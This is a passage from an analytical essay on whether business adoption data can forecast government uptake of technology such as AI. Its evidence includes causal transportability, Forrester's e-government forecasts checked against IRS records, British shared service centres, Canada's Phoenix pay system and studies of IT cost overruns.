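In the formula, y is the outcome, do(x) means that the researchers assign treatment x instead of observing who takes it, and z is an age group. The asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles results for each age group by New York's age distribution. The correction for jobs has the same form, with occupations in place of age groups and observed adoption rates in place of experimental results. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their approach can also help transfer statistical findings from one observational study to another.

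Demographers have reweighted in this way for a century. It is harder to justify believing that the rates within each group are the same in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim address this with a causal diagram, in which the researcher marks every mechanism that may differ between the populations. The researcher assumes that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both.

A forecaster who thinks that only the mix of occupations differs between business and government can estimate government's AI use by reweighting business data to match government's occupations. If the forecaster thinks that confidentiality rules also stop caseworkers from using AI, then the relationship between occupation and use differs too, and the reweighted figure estimates what adoption would be without those rules rather than forecasting actual adoption. If every mechanism might differ, business data don't help and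 the forecaster has to start again with data from government.

Choosing the wrong groups can make a comparison worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial recorded people's proficiency in a language but not their age. Proficiency tends to rise with age but has no influence on the treatment. If New Yorkers are more proficient because they learn younger, and ages are the same in both cities, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are more proficient because they are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why proficiency differs between the cities.

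Job titles can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agency's pay scale ties salary to grade, so the agency gives the title of manager to people an insurer would call clerks. Applying the insurer's adoption rate for managers to these employees would overestimate their expected AI use, and the agency would appear to lag even if they used AI as often as the insurer's employees doing the same tasks.

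Adjusting for occupation alone may also not be enough. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that workers with a degree were more likely to use generative AI even after allowing for occupation and industry, while those aged 55 to 69 were less likely to use it than those aged 25 to 54. If public employees are older or better educated than people in similar jobs in business, the adjustment should include age and education. After adjustments of this kind, the ten-point lead that Canadian public employees had over staff at the smallest private firms was no longer statistically significant. However, adjusting for industry may remove part of any real sector difference, because public administration is itself an industry and nearly everyone in it works for government.

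Late adoption is also not in itself a reason to expect a smaller effect. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if two populations differ only in how likely people are to receive a treatment, its effect carries over unchanged. By the same reasoning, an agency that buys a chatbot late but uses it exactly as an insurer would can expect the same saving. The saving changes if something about government changes how the chatbot affects work or staffing.

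### Reasons to expect a difference

Kraemer and Dedrick bring together several reasons from public administration research why government might adopt technology more slowly. Public bodies answer to more layers of oversight than firms do, so their managers have to justify how they buy, hire and build systems as well as the results. Errors can also do more harm, such as leaving pensioners without the cheques they live on or paroling a prisoner by mistake, so managers have good reason to test new systems for a long time. Firms fear failure too, but competition may make delay even more expensive for them.

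Not all of these pressures lead to older technology. Kraemer and Dedrick report that public computing managers placed a high value on buying state-of-the-art equipment. They suggest that, because procurement was so slow, managers were trying to avoid systems that would be obsolete on arrival. An agency that buys late may therefore skip a generation of technology, and a forecaster who simply shifts the business adoption curve by three years would miss this.

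If competition makes firms quick to adopt new practices, public bodies that face competition should be quick too. In *The diffusion of managerial innovations*, Palmer and Dunford (2001) asked human resource managers at large Australian organisations about nine new practices, including outsourcing, removing layers of management and hiring people for short projects. For the public sector, they chose government-owned commercial enterprises because these most resembled firms. Managers at these enterprises rated the intensity of competition at 4.10 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.38 in the private sector.

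Average use of the practices, also on a five-point scale, was 2.74 in 90 public organisations and 2.60 in 418 private ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval implied by these results runs from 0.04 points below the private average to 0.32 above it, so any public lag was probably small. We would expect this if competition matters more than ownership, but the sample lacked the ordinary ministries needed to test that properly. The practices were also ways of organising work, such as outsourcing, and adopting AI may involve obstacles that outsourcing does not.

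### The choice of comparison

Private industries differ from each other in technology use more than they differ from government. In October 2003, 82.4% of workers in private financial firms used a computer at work, compared with 51.9% in manufacturing and 30.4% in leisure and hospitality. Government, at 69.1%, ranked between finance and manufacturing, and state employees, at 73.5%, were ahead of federal and local ones. In late 2025, 43% of American public employees and 41% of private ones used AI, according to a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. Gallup attributes such differences to the type of role at least as much as to the sector.

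Forecasters who compare government with banks or technology firms have chosen some of the fastest adopters in business, and most other businesses lag behind those firms too. A fairer test of whether government is slow would compare a benefits agency with insurers of all kinds, including small ones with old systems, rather than only those whose chatbots were covered in the news.

Some organisations adopt technology late for reasons unrelated to whether they are public or private. *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, a study of how computing spread through American business, argues that firms put off complex technology until they have the know-how to run it. Consultants, service bureaus and simpler products gradually lower that barrier, and firms often buy the technology as a service before they run it themselves. A town council with no technical staff may be late for the same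 reason as a small manufacturer. If so, the council's lag should shrink as suppliers make AI easier to use, even if procurement rules stay the same.

The clearest signs of trouble in government come from large systems that a whole service depends on. Kraemer and Dedrick cite a 1995 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The report listed 11 agencies with serious problems in managing information or developing systems. Systems for air traffic control, veterans' claims and income tax were among those at risk. The report did not compare these agencies with firms attempting projects of similar size, so it does not show that business would have done better.

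Those failures, however, concern process integration, while the microcomputer study measured organisational adoption and the labour surveys measured individual use. Government can be ahead on both and still take years to rebuild a service around the technology. The official's chatbot, which would take in most new claims, is more like the veterans' claims system than a desktop computer. Government's early lead in desktop computing is therefore a poor reason to cut the three years from the official's forecast.

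## E-government forecasts made around 2000, checked against results

Around 2000, forecasters expected government to follow online retailers onto the web. Norris, Fletcher and Holden (2001), in *Is Your Local Government Plugged In?*, wrote that internet shops had led Americans to expect more convenience from local government, including online payment of taxes and fines. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, promised taxpayers the same service they received from private companies in its November 2000 plan, *Electronic Tax Administration*.

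That summer, the market research firm Forrester attached numbers and dates to the idea in *By 2006, US Government Will Collect $602 Billion Over The Net*. It expected that citizens would make online shopping part of their daily lives between 2002 and 2005 and then want the same speed and convenience from government, which would have to respond.

This is a better argument than the official's comparison of insurers with a benefits agency, because it includes a cause. The same people shop and pay taxes, so a habit learned while shopping could carry over to paying taxes. But Forrester had little evidence that it would. Lunney (2000) reports in *Study predicts e-government will gain momentum* that the forecast drew on interviews at 45 agencies. Forrester picked governments that already had e-government projects under way, so its sample had the same success bias as published adoption curves.

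### Scoring the Forrester forecast

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Governments collect 15% of taxes and fees online by 2006, or $602 billion | Exceeded before publication if all electronic payments count, probably missed if only web payments do |
| They receive 333 million online submissions in 2006 | Probably exceeded if bulk reports from businesses count, otherwise uncertain |
| They offer almost 14,000 online applications by 2006 | Plausible, but impossible to score without a national count |
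| They link departments' systems between 2002 and 2005 | Late |
| New laws drive a reorganisation of government from 2005 | Wrong |

The federal government was already collecting more than $602 billion a year electronically before Forrester made its forecast. In fiscal year 1997, it collected nearly $750 billion in corporate withholding taxes electronically, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Fact Sheet*. By then, most such money came through the Electronic Federal Tax Payment System (EFTPS), which had opened in November 1996. EFTPS handled 63 million payments worth over $1.5 trillion in 2000, according to the IRS's *Electronic Federal Tax Payment System Experiences Record Year* (2001). By 2005, it was handling 80.4 million payments worth $1.87 trillion a year, according to the Financial Management Service (2006), the Treasury bureau that collected federal revenue.

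Almost none of the money in 2000 was paid through a website. Businesses paid by telephone keypad, through software on an office computer, or through their bank. GCN's *E-Pay* (2001) reports that 13 large payroll companies sent about half the revenue over dedicated encrypted links. The Treasury was still testing a web version with about 3,000 invited businesses, which had paid $643 million through it by April 2001. The Treasury opened the site to everyone that September.

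| Period | All EFTPS payments | Through the website | Website share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About fiscal 2003 | nearly $1.5 trillion | over $90 billion | 6% |
| Calendar 2004 | nearly $1.6 trillion | over $148.5 billion | 9% |
| Fiscal 2007 | nearly $2.09 trillion | over $349 billion | 17% |

These figures come from a 2005 announcement by the Financial Management Service and from its general descriptions of its work. At the growth rate they imply, the website would have collected between $250 billion and $280 billion in 2006. A second federal portal, Pay.gov, collected $38 billion in fiscal 2007. To reach Forrester's total, other government websites, mostly state and local, would have needed to collect around $300 billion, which is unlikely, though not impossible. In late 2000, only 41 of the 1,881 local governments that answered the survey by Norris and colleagues accepted tax payments online.

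Forrester wrote of collecting money "over the Net", so the website figures are the fairer test, and they suggest the forecast was moderately too high. The two federal sites together took about 12% of federal collections in fiscal 2007, a year after Forrester expected 15% across all levels of government. If any electronic payment counts, the forecast was already too low by a factor of at least two and a half when it was published. A forecast that agencies will handle 15% of cases "with AI" would be similarly ambiguous unless the forecaster specified which tools count.

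Electronic payments were so high in 2000 largely because the law required them, not because of online shopping. The law implementing the North American Free Trade Agreement set a target of collecting 94% of federal tax deposits electronically by 1999. By 2001, every business that paid more than $200,000 a year in federal taxes had to use EFTPS. The IRS pointed out that over two million of the three million enrolled businesses were volunteers, but these were the smaller taxpayers. Even if two million volunteers had each paid the full $200,000, they would have accounted for only $400 billion, so at least about 70% of the money came from businesses that were required to use the system.

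The forecast of 333 million submissions has a similar definition problem. Taxpayers filed over 80 million federal returns electronically in fiscal 2006 (IRS, 2007), about a quarter of the forecast total. Banks and employers also send the IRS information returns, which report interest, fees and other income they paid people. The IRS estimated that it received 219 million of these electronically in 2000 and projected 337 million for 2001, more than Forrester forecast for all governments in the country in 2006. Forrester included reports from businesses in its forecast, but it may not have meant to count files that a bank's computer sends in bulk to another computer.

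Forrester's figure of 14,000 online applications was not extravagant either. Answers to the survey of local governments add up to about 1,200 online services running in late 2000, such as forms for reporting potholes, and about 6,500 planned. If those 1,881 governments had carried out all their plans, they alone would have supplied more than half of Forrester's total. Forrester also expected local governments to receive federal money by 2005 to bring online services to people without internet access. This forecast is too vague to score, because 7.4% of the local governments that answered a question about such efforts were already using federal programmes in 2000.

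Forrester later provided evidence against its own timetable of phases. It called the results of the federal e-government programme "less than impressive" and found most agencies still handling small transactions, such as forms and applications. Most citizens used the internet elsewhere in their lives but still phoned or visited government offices and did not fully trust the web. This undermines the main step in the original argument, that habits would carry over from shopping. Forrester then proposed three new phases, the last of which again lay in the future.

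The predicted reorganisation also did not happen on time. Forrester predicted that when people saw the structure of government laid out on the web, they would ask why agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health offered overlapping services. People may well have asked this, but the two were still separate agencies in 2006.

### Electronic filing and the 1998 goal

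Tax returns allow a cleaner test than payments because the IRS counted them the same way for years. In 1998, when taxpayers filed about 20% of individual returns electronically, Congress set a goal of 80% for all tax and information returns by 2007. The IRS Oversight Board's *Electronic Filing 2008* (2009) reports that about 57.5% of individual returns and 48% of all major returns were filed electronically. By then, the board had approved a new deadline of 2012.

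The share of individual returns filed electronically reached 80.4% in 2012, five years after the original deadline, according to the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee's *Annual Report to Congress* (2013). All major returns together missed the second deadline too, at 70.7%, as the Oversight Board had warned they would in a report covered by the Journal of Accountancy. The combined share passed 80% between 2013 and 2020. In fiscal 2020, 88% of individual, employment and tax-exempt returns were filed electronically, according to figures published by Tax Notes. The combined share would still have been above 80% if every company, partnership and trust had filed on paper.

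The 1998 goal was meant to push the IRS, so it should not count as a failed forecast. The agency's statisticians made a forecast in November 2000, mostly by extending current trends and adding changes that were already certain, which required no evidence from online retail. They expected taxpayers to file 49.8% of individual returns electronically in 2006 and 51.2% in 2007. The actual figures were about 54%, according to the IRS Oversight Board, and 57.5%. The trend forecast was therefore 4 to 6 percentage points too low after six or seven years, while the goal, if treated as a forecast, would have been 22 points too high. This is only one case, but it shows that when the target sector has its own record, a timing forecast based on that record can be hard to beat.

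The IRS also had a fair early indication of the ceiling for electronic filing. In a 2000 survey, only 26% of taxpayers had used an electronic filing product in the past year, but 79% had used one or would consider it. The share of individual returns filed electronically passed 79% in 2012 and kept rising. By 2025 it was over 95% of processed returns, according to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*. The survey figure was about 16 points below the 2025 share, but it was still useful in 2000, when actual use was much lower. Lilien and colleagues advise estimating the ceiling in this way, by asking potential adopters.

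People had tax-specific reasons to file electronically. They received refunds in half the time, and some preparers offered loans against the refund. In every group the IRS studied, electronic filers were more likely than other taxpayers to be owed money. In 2000, taxpayers who still owed tax sent only 2.3 million of the 35.4 million electronic returns. This pattern looks more like the probit model, in which people adopt when the gain is worth it to them, than like a habit spreading from online shopping.

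Employment taxes show how much the result depends on what is counted. Employers made over 94% of their deposits electronically in fiscal 2000, measured in dollars, but filed only 27.7% of their employment tax returns that way in 2012. A projection in the Journal of Accountancy put the 2015 figure at about 33%. The deposits and returns were for the same taxes, and the same employers sent them to the same government. But large firms accounted for most of the dollars and had to pay electronically, while each return counts equally whatever the size of the employer. A forecaster who used the payment figures to predict the spread of electronic returns would have been more than a decade too early.

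### Stage models and their tests

Academics also divided e-government into phases. *Developing fully functional E-government* (Layne and Lee, 2001) gave the best-known version, which drew on government websites of the time and had four stages. Governments start with a catalogue, posting information and forms online. They then add transactions, so that a resident can renew a licence or pay a fine online. The third stage, vertical integration, links systems for the same function at different levels of government, such as a town's business register and the state's. The last stage, horizontal integration, links different functions, so that someone opening a restaurant could register the business, get a tax number and apply for a food permit in one place.

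A stage model becomes a forecast when someone assumes that each stage leads to the next. A count of websites in 2000 is then evidence that government will eventually reorganise itself. On that assumption, American local government had started well. In the survey by Norris and colleagues, 83% of the cities and counties had a website, and two-thirds of the sites were less than three years old. Few sites did much beyond providing information. Among governments with a site, 18% could take requests for services online and 15% requests for records. Many governments planned to do more. Of those that had a site or expected one within a year, 43% intended to accept licence and permit fees online.

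Later surveys did not find the predicted sequence. In *Models of E-Government: Are They Correct?* (2008), Coursey and Norris compared the models with three surveys of American local governments and concluded that the models neither described nor predicted how e-government had developed. Norris and Reddick repeated the comparison with two nationwide surveys in *Local E-Government in the United States* (2013). Local governments had added to their websites step by step. The sites mainly provided information and services, with a few transactions and limited interaction, and most communication went from government to citizens. Norris and Reddick found little or no evidence that these changes had transformed local government.

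Norris and Reddick partly blame the early writers for technological determinism, the belief that a technology has much the same consequences wherever people adopt it. Cross-sector analogy rests on a similar assumption. Norris and Reddick also think the early writers neglected the history of computing in government, and that American public administration tends to change in small steps.

The obstacles that governments reported in 2000 help explain why progress through the early stages was a poor guide to the later ones. Two-thirds lacked technical staff and just over half lacked money, while only 12% reported too little support from elected officials. A council can hire a web designer or buy payment software on its own, but linking its records with those of the county or the state requires other governments to agree on who controls the data and who pays. Few councils had tried this in 2000,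 so a survey could hardly show how difficult it would be.

Early effects on staffing also fell far short of transformation. Of the 782 local governments that described how e-government had changed them, 44% reported greater demands on staff and 1.4% reported fewer staff, though a quarter thought their processes had become more efficient. Norris and colleagues reasonably expected extra work at first, since most of the websites were new. Their figures are better evidence about the extra work of starting than about what a mature online service would save.

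### Were the models meant as forecasts?

Defenders of stage models can reply that the models describe what governments should aim for and do not predict what will happen. There is some support for this. Layne and Lee wrote to help administrators think about e-government in their own organisations. A later extension of their work, *E-government maturity models*, recommends that governments focus information technology on their core activities and treat service users as the main stakeholders in future investment. Such advice can be good even if most governments ignore it.

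This reply defends the models but makes them useless for prediction. If the stages are only recommendations, reaching the transaction stage is no evidence that a government will go further. Forrester can't use this defence, because it gave dates for its phases.

The critics may also have checked too soon. Norris and Reddick published only twelve years after Layne and Lee, and government can reach a goal several years late, as it did with electronic filing. The IRS is a good place to look for late transformation because it now receives nearly all individual returns electronically.

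The IRS's handling of the remaining paper suggests that more time has not been enough. *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* reports that paper made up only 6% of individual returns in the 2025 filing season but 72% of the processing costs, because a paper return costs 43 times as much to process as an electronic one. The IRS had planned to scan all of its paper individual and employment returns and process them digitally that season. By May, contractors had scanned 517,000, or 5% of the goal. GAO, the auditor for Congress, found in 2026 that the IRS still had a larger backlog of taxpayer letters than before the pandemic and no plan to reduce it.

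This evidence comes from one national agency, the IRS, while Norris and Reddick studied cities and counties. Governments in other countries may have gone further. But digitising paper within one agency should be easier than integrating several, and the IRS has had a quarter of a century to do it since the stage models appeared. No evidence could count against a defender's claim that transformation will come eventually, because the claim has no date, and a finance ministry could not use it to set a budget.

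### Standard transactions and reorganisation

The forecasts from around 2000 were most accurate about the volume of standard transactions and least accurate about the reorganisation of government. They were right about the direction of change for both payments and returns, but their timing was often wrong by several years, and the apparent size of the error depended on the definition used. Individual tax filing eventually became almost entirely electronic.

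One reason is that an agency can accept electronic transactions without changing much else. An electronic tax return asks for the same information as a paper one, and the same agency receives it under the same law. Private firms also did much of the work. Payroll companies sent half of the EFTPS revenue in 2001, and paid preparers submitted about 70% of electronic individual returns in 2008. Much of the apparent adoption by government was therefore adoption by accountants and payroll firms, which already used computers and could spread the cost over many clients.

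Online retail also provided evidence only about transactions. It had shown that people would fill in a form and pay on a screen, but not that organisations merge once their customers notice that they overlap. A badly organised shop loses customers and has to change or close, but taxpayers who dislike how two agencies divide their work can only complain to legislators, who may have good reasons to keep both. Forrester's prediction of a reorganised government therefore had no real counterpart in online retail.

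Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way. A prediction that AI will sort most standard benefit claims resembles the electronic filing case, so it is plausible that AI will eventually sort most of them, though the predicted date could be several years off. A prediction that AI will lead governments to merge departments or remove layers of management is closer to Forrester's final phase. Rapid growth in business use of AI supports that prediction only if firms have already reorganised in this way, for reasons that also apply to government.

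## Enterprise resource planning: why business savings did not carry over

Many firms reorganised around enterprise resource planning (ERP), an earlier technology that puts an organisation's finance, personnel, payroll and purchasing on one software system. From the late 1980s, large companies also began moving this back-office work into shared service centres, each serving several divisions. Governments copied both and expected the same savings. By 2012, shared service centres served over 80% of Britain's central government employees, so a prediction that government would follow business in adopting them would have been right, but the forecasts of savings were much less accurate.

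### How a company makes the saving

A company with ten divisions may start with ten payroll offices and ten ways of approving an invoice. Head office picks one way of doing each task and sets up the ERP system to match, so clerks enter each figure once and software handles routine approvals. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving corporate functions using shared services* (2007), the most efficient centres approve small invoices automatically and check them afterwards, and pay larger ones unless someone objects within an agreed period. Once the work is uniform, one centre can do it for all ten divisions with fewer staff, which spreads the cost of software, managers and buildings over more transactions.

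Someone must be able to make the divisions take part. The National Audit Office's *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres* (2012) found private firms switching off divisions' old systems to make sure that the divisions joined as agreed.

In this invented example, whether a shared payroll centre saves money depends on how many divisions accept its standard procedure. Ten divisions each spend £1 million a year on payroll. The centre costs £3 million a year to keep open, plus £0.5 million for each division that accepts the standard procedure or £0.8 million for each that keeps its own.

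| Who joins | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £10.0m | None |
| All ten, with the standard procedure | £8.0m | 20% |
| Seven, with the standard procedure | £9.5m | 5% |
| Seven, two of them with their own procedures | £10.1m | -1% |

In the last row, half of the divisions still do exactly what head office wanted, but the entire saving is gone. A forecaster who carries over the 20% saving also assumes that every division will join and accept the standard.

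### A forecast from company averages

In 2004, Sir Peter Gershon's review of public sector efficiency recommended shared services to the British government. The Cabinet Office then estimated that they could save £1.4 billion a year, or 20% of the roughly £7 billion that central and local government spent annually on finance and personnel work. It based the 20% on savings at other organisations, mainly companies.

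The company evidence was already weaker than that. A survey by PA Consulting found that large British companies with shared services had cut operating costs by 22% in 2001, but only by 12% in 2006. The National Audit Office suggested that the later companies had less to save because they had already streamlined their work. In an international survey by Accenture, savings of 11% to 15% were the most common. A 12% saving would have been worth £840 million to the government. PA Consulting and Accenture sell advice on such projects, and their figures do not subtract the cost of setting up the centres.

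The auditors nevertheless called 20% a realistic aspiration, because two of the government's more established centres were delivering or projecting gross savings of 20% to 30%. One served the National Health Service and the other the Prison Service. Both centres were only a year or two old, so most of the savings were still forecasts.

### Five centres, one clear success

By March 2011, the government had spent £1.4 billion on building five centres and running their main services, instead of the planned £0.9 billion. It had expected a net saving of £159 million by then, but the National Audit Office could not find any overall net benefit. The two centres that were still tracking their savings had together cost £255 million more than they had saved.

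The centres' problems arose mainly in operation. They cost £648 million to set up, only 12% more than planned, but the rest of the spending came to about £750 million, more than twice the plan. Most departments had not required their agencies to join, so three centres had fewer customers than expected and two could potentially have handled twice the work. Those that joined often kept their own procedures. Although the Cabinet Office was promoting shared services, some of its own employees would not use the system directly, and the centre that served them had to do extra work by hand.

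The Department for Transport's centre had a net cost of £129 million and saved £1.3 million in 2010–11. At that rate it would take 99 years to break even. Its severance costs were £4.5 million instead of the expected £28.3 million, which helped the set-up budget. But three of the five centres avoided severance costs because staff left or moved to other jobs in their departments, and moving staff lowers back-office costs without reducing the government's wage bill.

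The one success was the Ministry of Justice's centre, which had begun as the Prison Service's. It broke even within the five years that the auditors had forecast in 2007, and was by then saving a net £33 million a year. One executive had championed the centre throughout and made sure that customers joined on schedule and took standard services. The Prison Service was also a single organisation with 128 establishments, much like a company with many branches. One case is not enough to show which of these conditions mattered most, but companies' savings depend on them.

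### Lower prices without a common system

In December 2012, the Cabinet Office published a plan for private contractors to run two new centres for groups of departments. It forecast savings of up to £128 million a year once departments had joined and moved to a common system. It expected later improvements in how departments worked to raise this to between £300 million and £400 million.

After two and a half years, departments had saved £90 million and spent £94 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Shared service centres* (2016). At the forecast rate of £128 million a year, they would have saved £320 million. The comparison is harsh because the forecast assumed that the centres were fully working. The programme had nearly recovered its costs to date, which typically takes companies up to five years.

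But £86 million of the savings came from lower charges, and only £4 million from changes in how departments worked. The contractors had cut prices by 21% and 25% at the start, close to the 20% that companies report. They expected to make losses at those prices until customers moved to the common systems, so they were in effect paying for part of the saving, which they could not do indefinitely. By 2016, only two of 26 organisations had moved, both late, and several departments had withdrawn from one of the centres before it provided them with any services.

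The departments' business cases help explain the delays. Sixteen departments and agencies expected a combined net gain of £283 million over ten years, with half going to two of them. The Treasury expected to lose £1 million by joining. A company's head office could have accepted a small loss in one division for a larger overall gain, but the Cabinet Office had no power to decide for the departments. Each department could delay its move for good reasons and so raise costs for the others.

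### Five clusters and no single owner

The government's third attempt began in 2018, and in 2021 the Cabinet Office reorganised it into five groups of departments, called clusters. Each cluster was to have its own shared service centre by 2028. The Cabinet Office expected operating costs to fall by 10% to 15%, but the National Audit Office's *Government shared services* (2022) could not establish how the Cabinet Office had arrived at those figures.

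The Cabinet Office chose not to calculate the costs and benefits of the whole programme because earlier business cases had been so inaccurate. It left the estimates to the clusters and argued that evidence from other industries was enough to assume savings. It was still relying on business experience after two disappointing rounds, although central government had been running its own centres for about fifteen years.

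By March 2026, the Treasury had committed £1.15 billion and the programme had cost £459 million since 2020. Departments expected a net benefit of £1.0 billion over the programme's lifetime. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) found progress on procurement and planning, but no single owner with a clear mandate to make departments join. Only the cluster for overseas staff was in normal operation, and the Ministry of Defence was due to finish joining in March 2029, after the deadline. The Treasury was funding three of the clusters but had not firmly agreed to join one.

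Savings on back-office work alone could hardly produce the expected benefit. That work cost the main departments about £525 million in 2020–21, so a cut of 10% to 15% would save £53 million to £79 million a year. At that rate, the roughly £1.39 billion that four clusters plan to invest would take 18 to 26 years to recover. Their business cases also include less certain benefits, such as productivity gains, and some clusters fear that other government programmes have counted the same gains. But many departments had to replace ageing systems anyway, and the Cabinet Office estimated that doing so one department at a time would have cost £1.7 billion.

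### Why finance moved first

Finance and personnel departments in the same clusters fared very differently. In 2023, finance officials worked with colleagues in personnel, grants and purchasing on a common model of back-office processes called NOVA. It sets out the steps, decisions and responsibilities for each process, such as hiring. Finance and grants teams took part fully. Personnel officials helped design the model but did not put their own standard into practice in time. Purchasing officials opted out of all but one process.

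Finance teams had already adopted their standard, and most clusters found finance the easiest function to prepare for the move. Personnel work was, or had been, behind schedule in every cluster except the overseas one and the civilian part of Defence. The National Audit Office expected Defence's military personnel system to be at least a year late and to delay other functions that need its data.

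This comparison keeps the government, the software and the period the same, so it is better evidence for the importance of a common standard than a comparison between government and companies. Finance may also have been easier to standardise than personnel. In the overseas cluster, its data were better organised and its policies varied less. Either explanation gives forecasters a reason to check whether a common standard is already in use before predicting a saving.

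Having one senior official in charge was not enough either. From 2023, the same official sponsored both shared services and a new central recruitment system. The Cabinet Office expected every cluster to use the system but never formally required it. Some clusters preferred to build recruitment into their own ERP systems, and in October 2025 the Cabinet Office agreed. It estimated the change would cost £26 million to £38 million.

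### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government tried to make the same kind of saving on payroll. In 2009, it began replacing a 40-year-old pay system that served 290,000 employees. It budgeted C$310 million to adapt a commercial package, named Phoenix, and to centralise pay work for 46 departments and agencies in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save C$70 million a year from 2016–17, mainly by replacing about 1,200 pay positions with 550.

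The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces most of that saving to the assumption that pay advisors would become more productive. Before the reform, each advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files. The government expected this to rise to 200 after centralisation and to at least 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015, advisors in Miramichi were managing about 150, largely because many were new to the work. Experienced advisors had often chosen not to move there.

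The Miramichi centre was taking over pay for 184,000 employees. At 150 files per advisor, it would have needed about 1,230 advisors, but it had 460. The executives in charge knew about the shortfall seven months before launch. They kept the savings forecast and did not hire more people.

They were also short of money. The contractor, IBM, estimated in 2012 that the software would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed over 100 important functions, including the processing of requests for retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. They cancelled the pilot because of serious defects and launched the system in February 2016. In April 2017, about half of the employees paid through Phoenix had an error in their pay.

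The cost far exceeded any saving. GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* reports that in June 2025 a senior federal official put the cost of fixing the pay problems at over C$5 billion. That is about 70 years of the forecast savings. The government now plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than C$4.2 billion. That estimate leaves out important costs that departments will face in the move, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026).

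Michael Ferguson, Canada's Auditor General in 2018, called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". His office found that the executives had put the budget and timetable ahead of what the system needed to do. The deputy minister, the department's top official, relied on them for information and had no independent advice. In his *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018), Ferguson added that the audit showed how the project had failed but could not explain why. He also told MPs that government culture stood in the way of results (House of Commons of Canada, 2018). He may be right, but an audit of one government project cannot show that a company would have avoided the same mistakes.

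Complicated pay rules made the project harder. A later study for the government concluded that the government should have simplified the rules before changing the system. In 2026, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that simplification was still slow. Officials had proposed only one of the simplifications identified in 2022 to the unions, and had not reached agreement on it. The government was therefore paying for additions to Dayforce to handle the old rules.

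### Is the public sector to blame?

Companies also lose control of IT projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six was far worse, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. They found little difference between public agencies and private companies.

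Those figures imply that most projects kept close to their budgets. The sixth of projects that overran by 200% add 33 percentage points to the average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. In *Overspend? Late? Failure?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) found a similar pattern across 1,355 public sector projects. The typical project had no cost overrun, but 18% exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter. Among projects that used standard software, as ERP projects do, the figure was 24%.

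In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, a larger study of 5,392 projects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that overruns follow a power law, which makes extreme overruns much more common than they would be under a bell curve. They suggest the cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can spread to the rest. An ERP system is especially exposed because its purpose is to connect functions that used to run separately.

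The evidence for the comparison between sectors is weaker than the evidence for extreme overruns. About 92% of the projects in the 2011 study were public, leaving roughly 120 private ones, of which perhaps 20 would be in the worst sixth. Companies can also hide their failures more easily than agencies. The study compared costs and delays, so public projects could have similar overruns to private ones and still save less once they are running.

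Some company failures resembled the government ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how the clothing company Levi Strauss set out in 2003 to replace a mix of national computer systems with a single ERP system. The budget was under $5 million. When the company switched over, it could not fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008, it took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. Levi Strauss's head office could impose a common system, so having an owner with that power does not guarantee success.

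Some public bodies also report savings like those of companies. The National Audit Office noted in 2016 that British local authorities typically claim to have saved more than 20% a year with shared services. These authorities and the Prison Service's centre make it hard to blame public ownership itself. British central government had particular difficulty because it asked separate departments to act like divisions of one company.

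### Counting only the survivors

The 20% figure came from companies that had working shared service centres. Companies that had abandoned the idea had no centre to report on, and those with poor results had less reason to publicise them. The figure is therefore subject to survivorship bias, as are published adoption curves.

Suppose ten companies try shared services. Six save 20%, three save nothing and one gives up. A survey of only the six that saved money would show an average saving of 20%, but the average over all ten is 12%, before counting the money the tenth company wasted. No one has measured how large this effect was in the surveys behind the British forecast. It was probably not the main reason for the shortfall, since even a 12% saving would have far exceeded what the first five centres achieved.

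Government forecasters then made a similar error with cases from within government. When the auditors judged the 20% figure realistic in 2007, they relied on two of the most advanced centres in government. One of them, the Prison Service's, was the only one of the five centres examined in 2012 that could show it had broken even.

### What a reference class would have predicted

The curriculum expert in Kahneman and Lovallo's story made a better forecast than the rest of the team by using a reference class, which includes failures. In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Lovallo and Kahneman set out a procedure for doing this. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, finds the spread of their results and estimates where the new project belongs in it. The forecaster then moves that estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted results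 before.

In 2012, the Cabinet Office could have based its forecast on the first five centres. Only one had demonstrably broken even and most had struggled to attract customers, so a cautious forecaster would have expected departments to join the new centres late and savings to fall well short of £128 million a year, and both happened. The same forecaster might have been too pessimistic about costs, which the new centres had nearly covered by 2016. Five cases are enough to show that a forecast is optimistic, but too few to produce a precise one.

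The present programme's expected net benefit of £1.0 billion matches the total in four clusters' business cases. Those cases also include £1.39 billion of investment, so the benefits before investment are about £2.38 billion. The total excludes Defence because it had no final figures.

| Assumption | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | £0.99bn |
| Investment costs 27% more, the average overrun for IT projects | £0.62bn |
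| The largest cluster alone overruns by 200% | -£0.50bn |
| Benefits are half of those planned | -£0.20bn |
| Benefits are 28% of those planned, as in the savings to 2016 | -£0.72bn |

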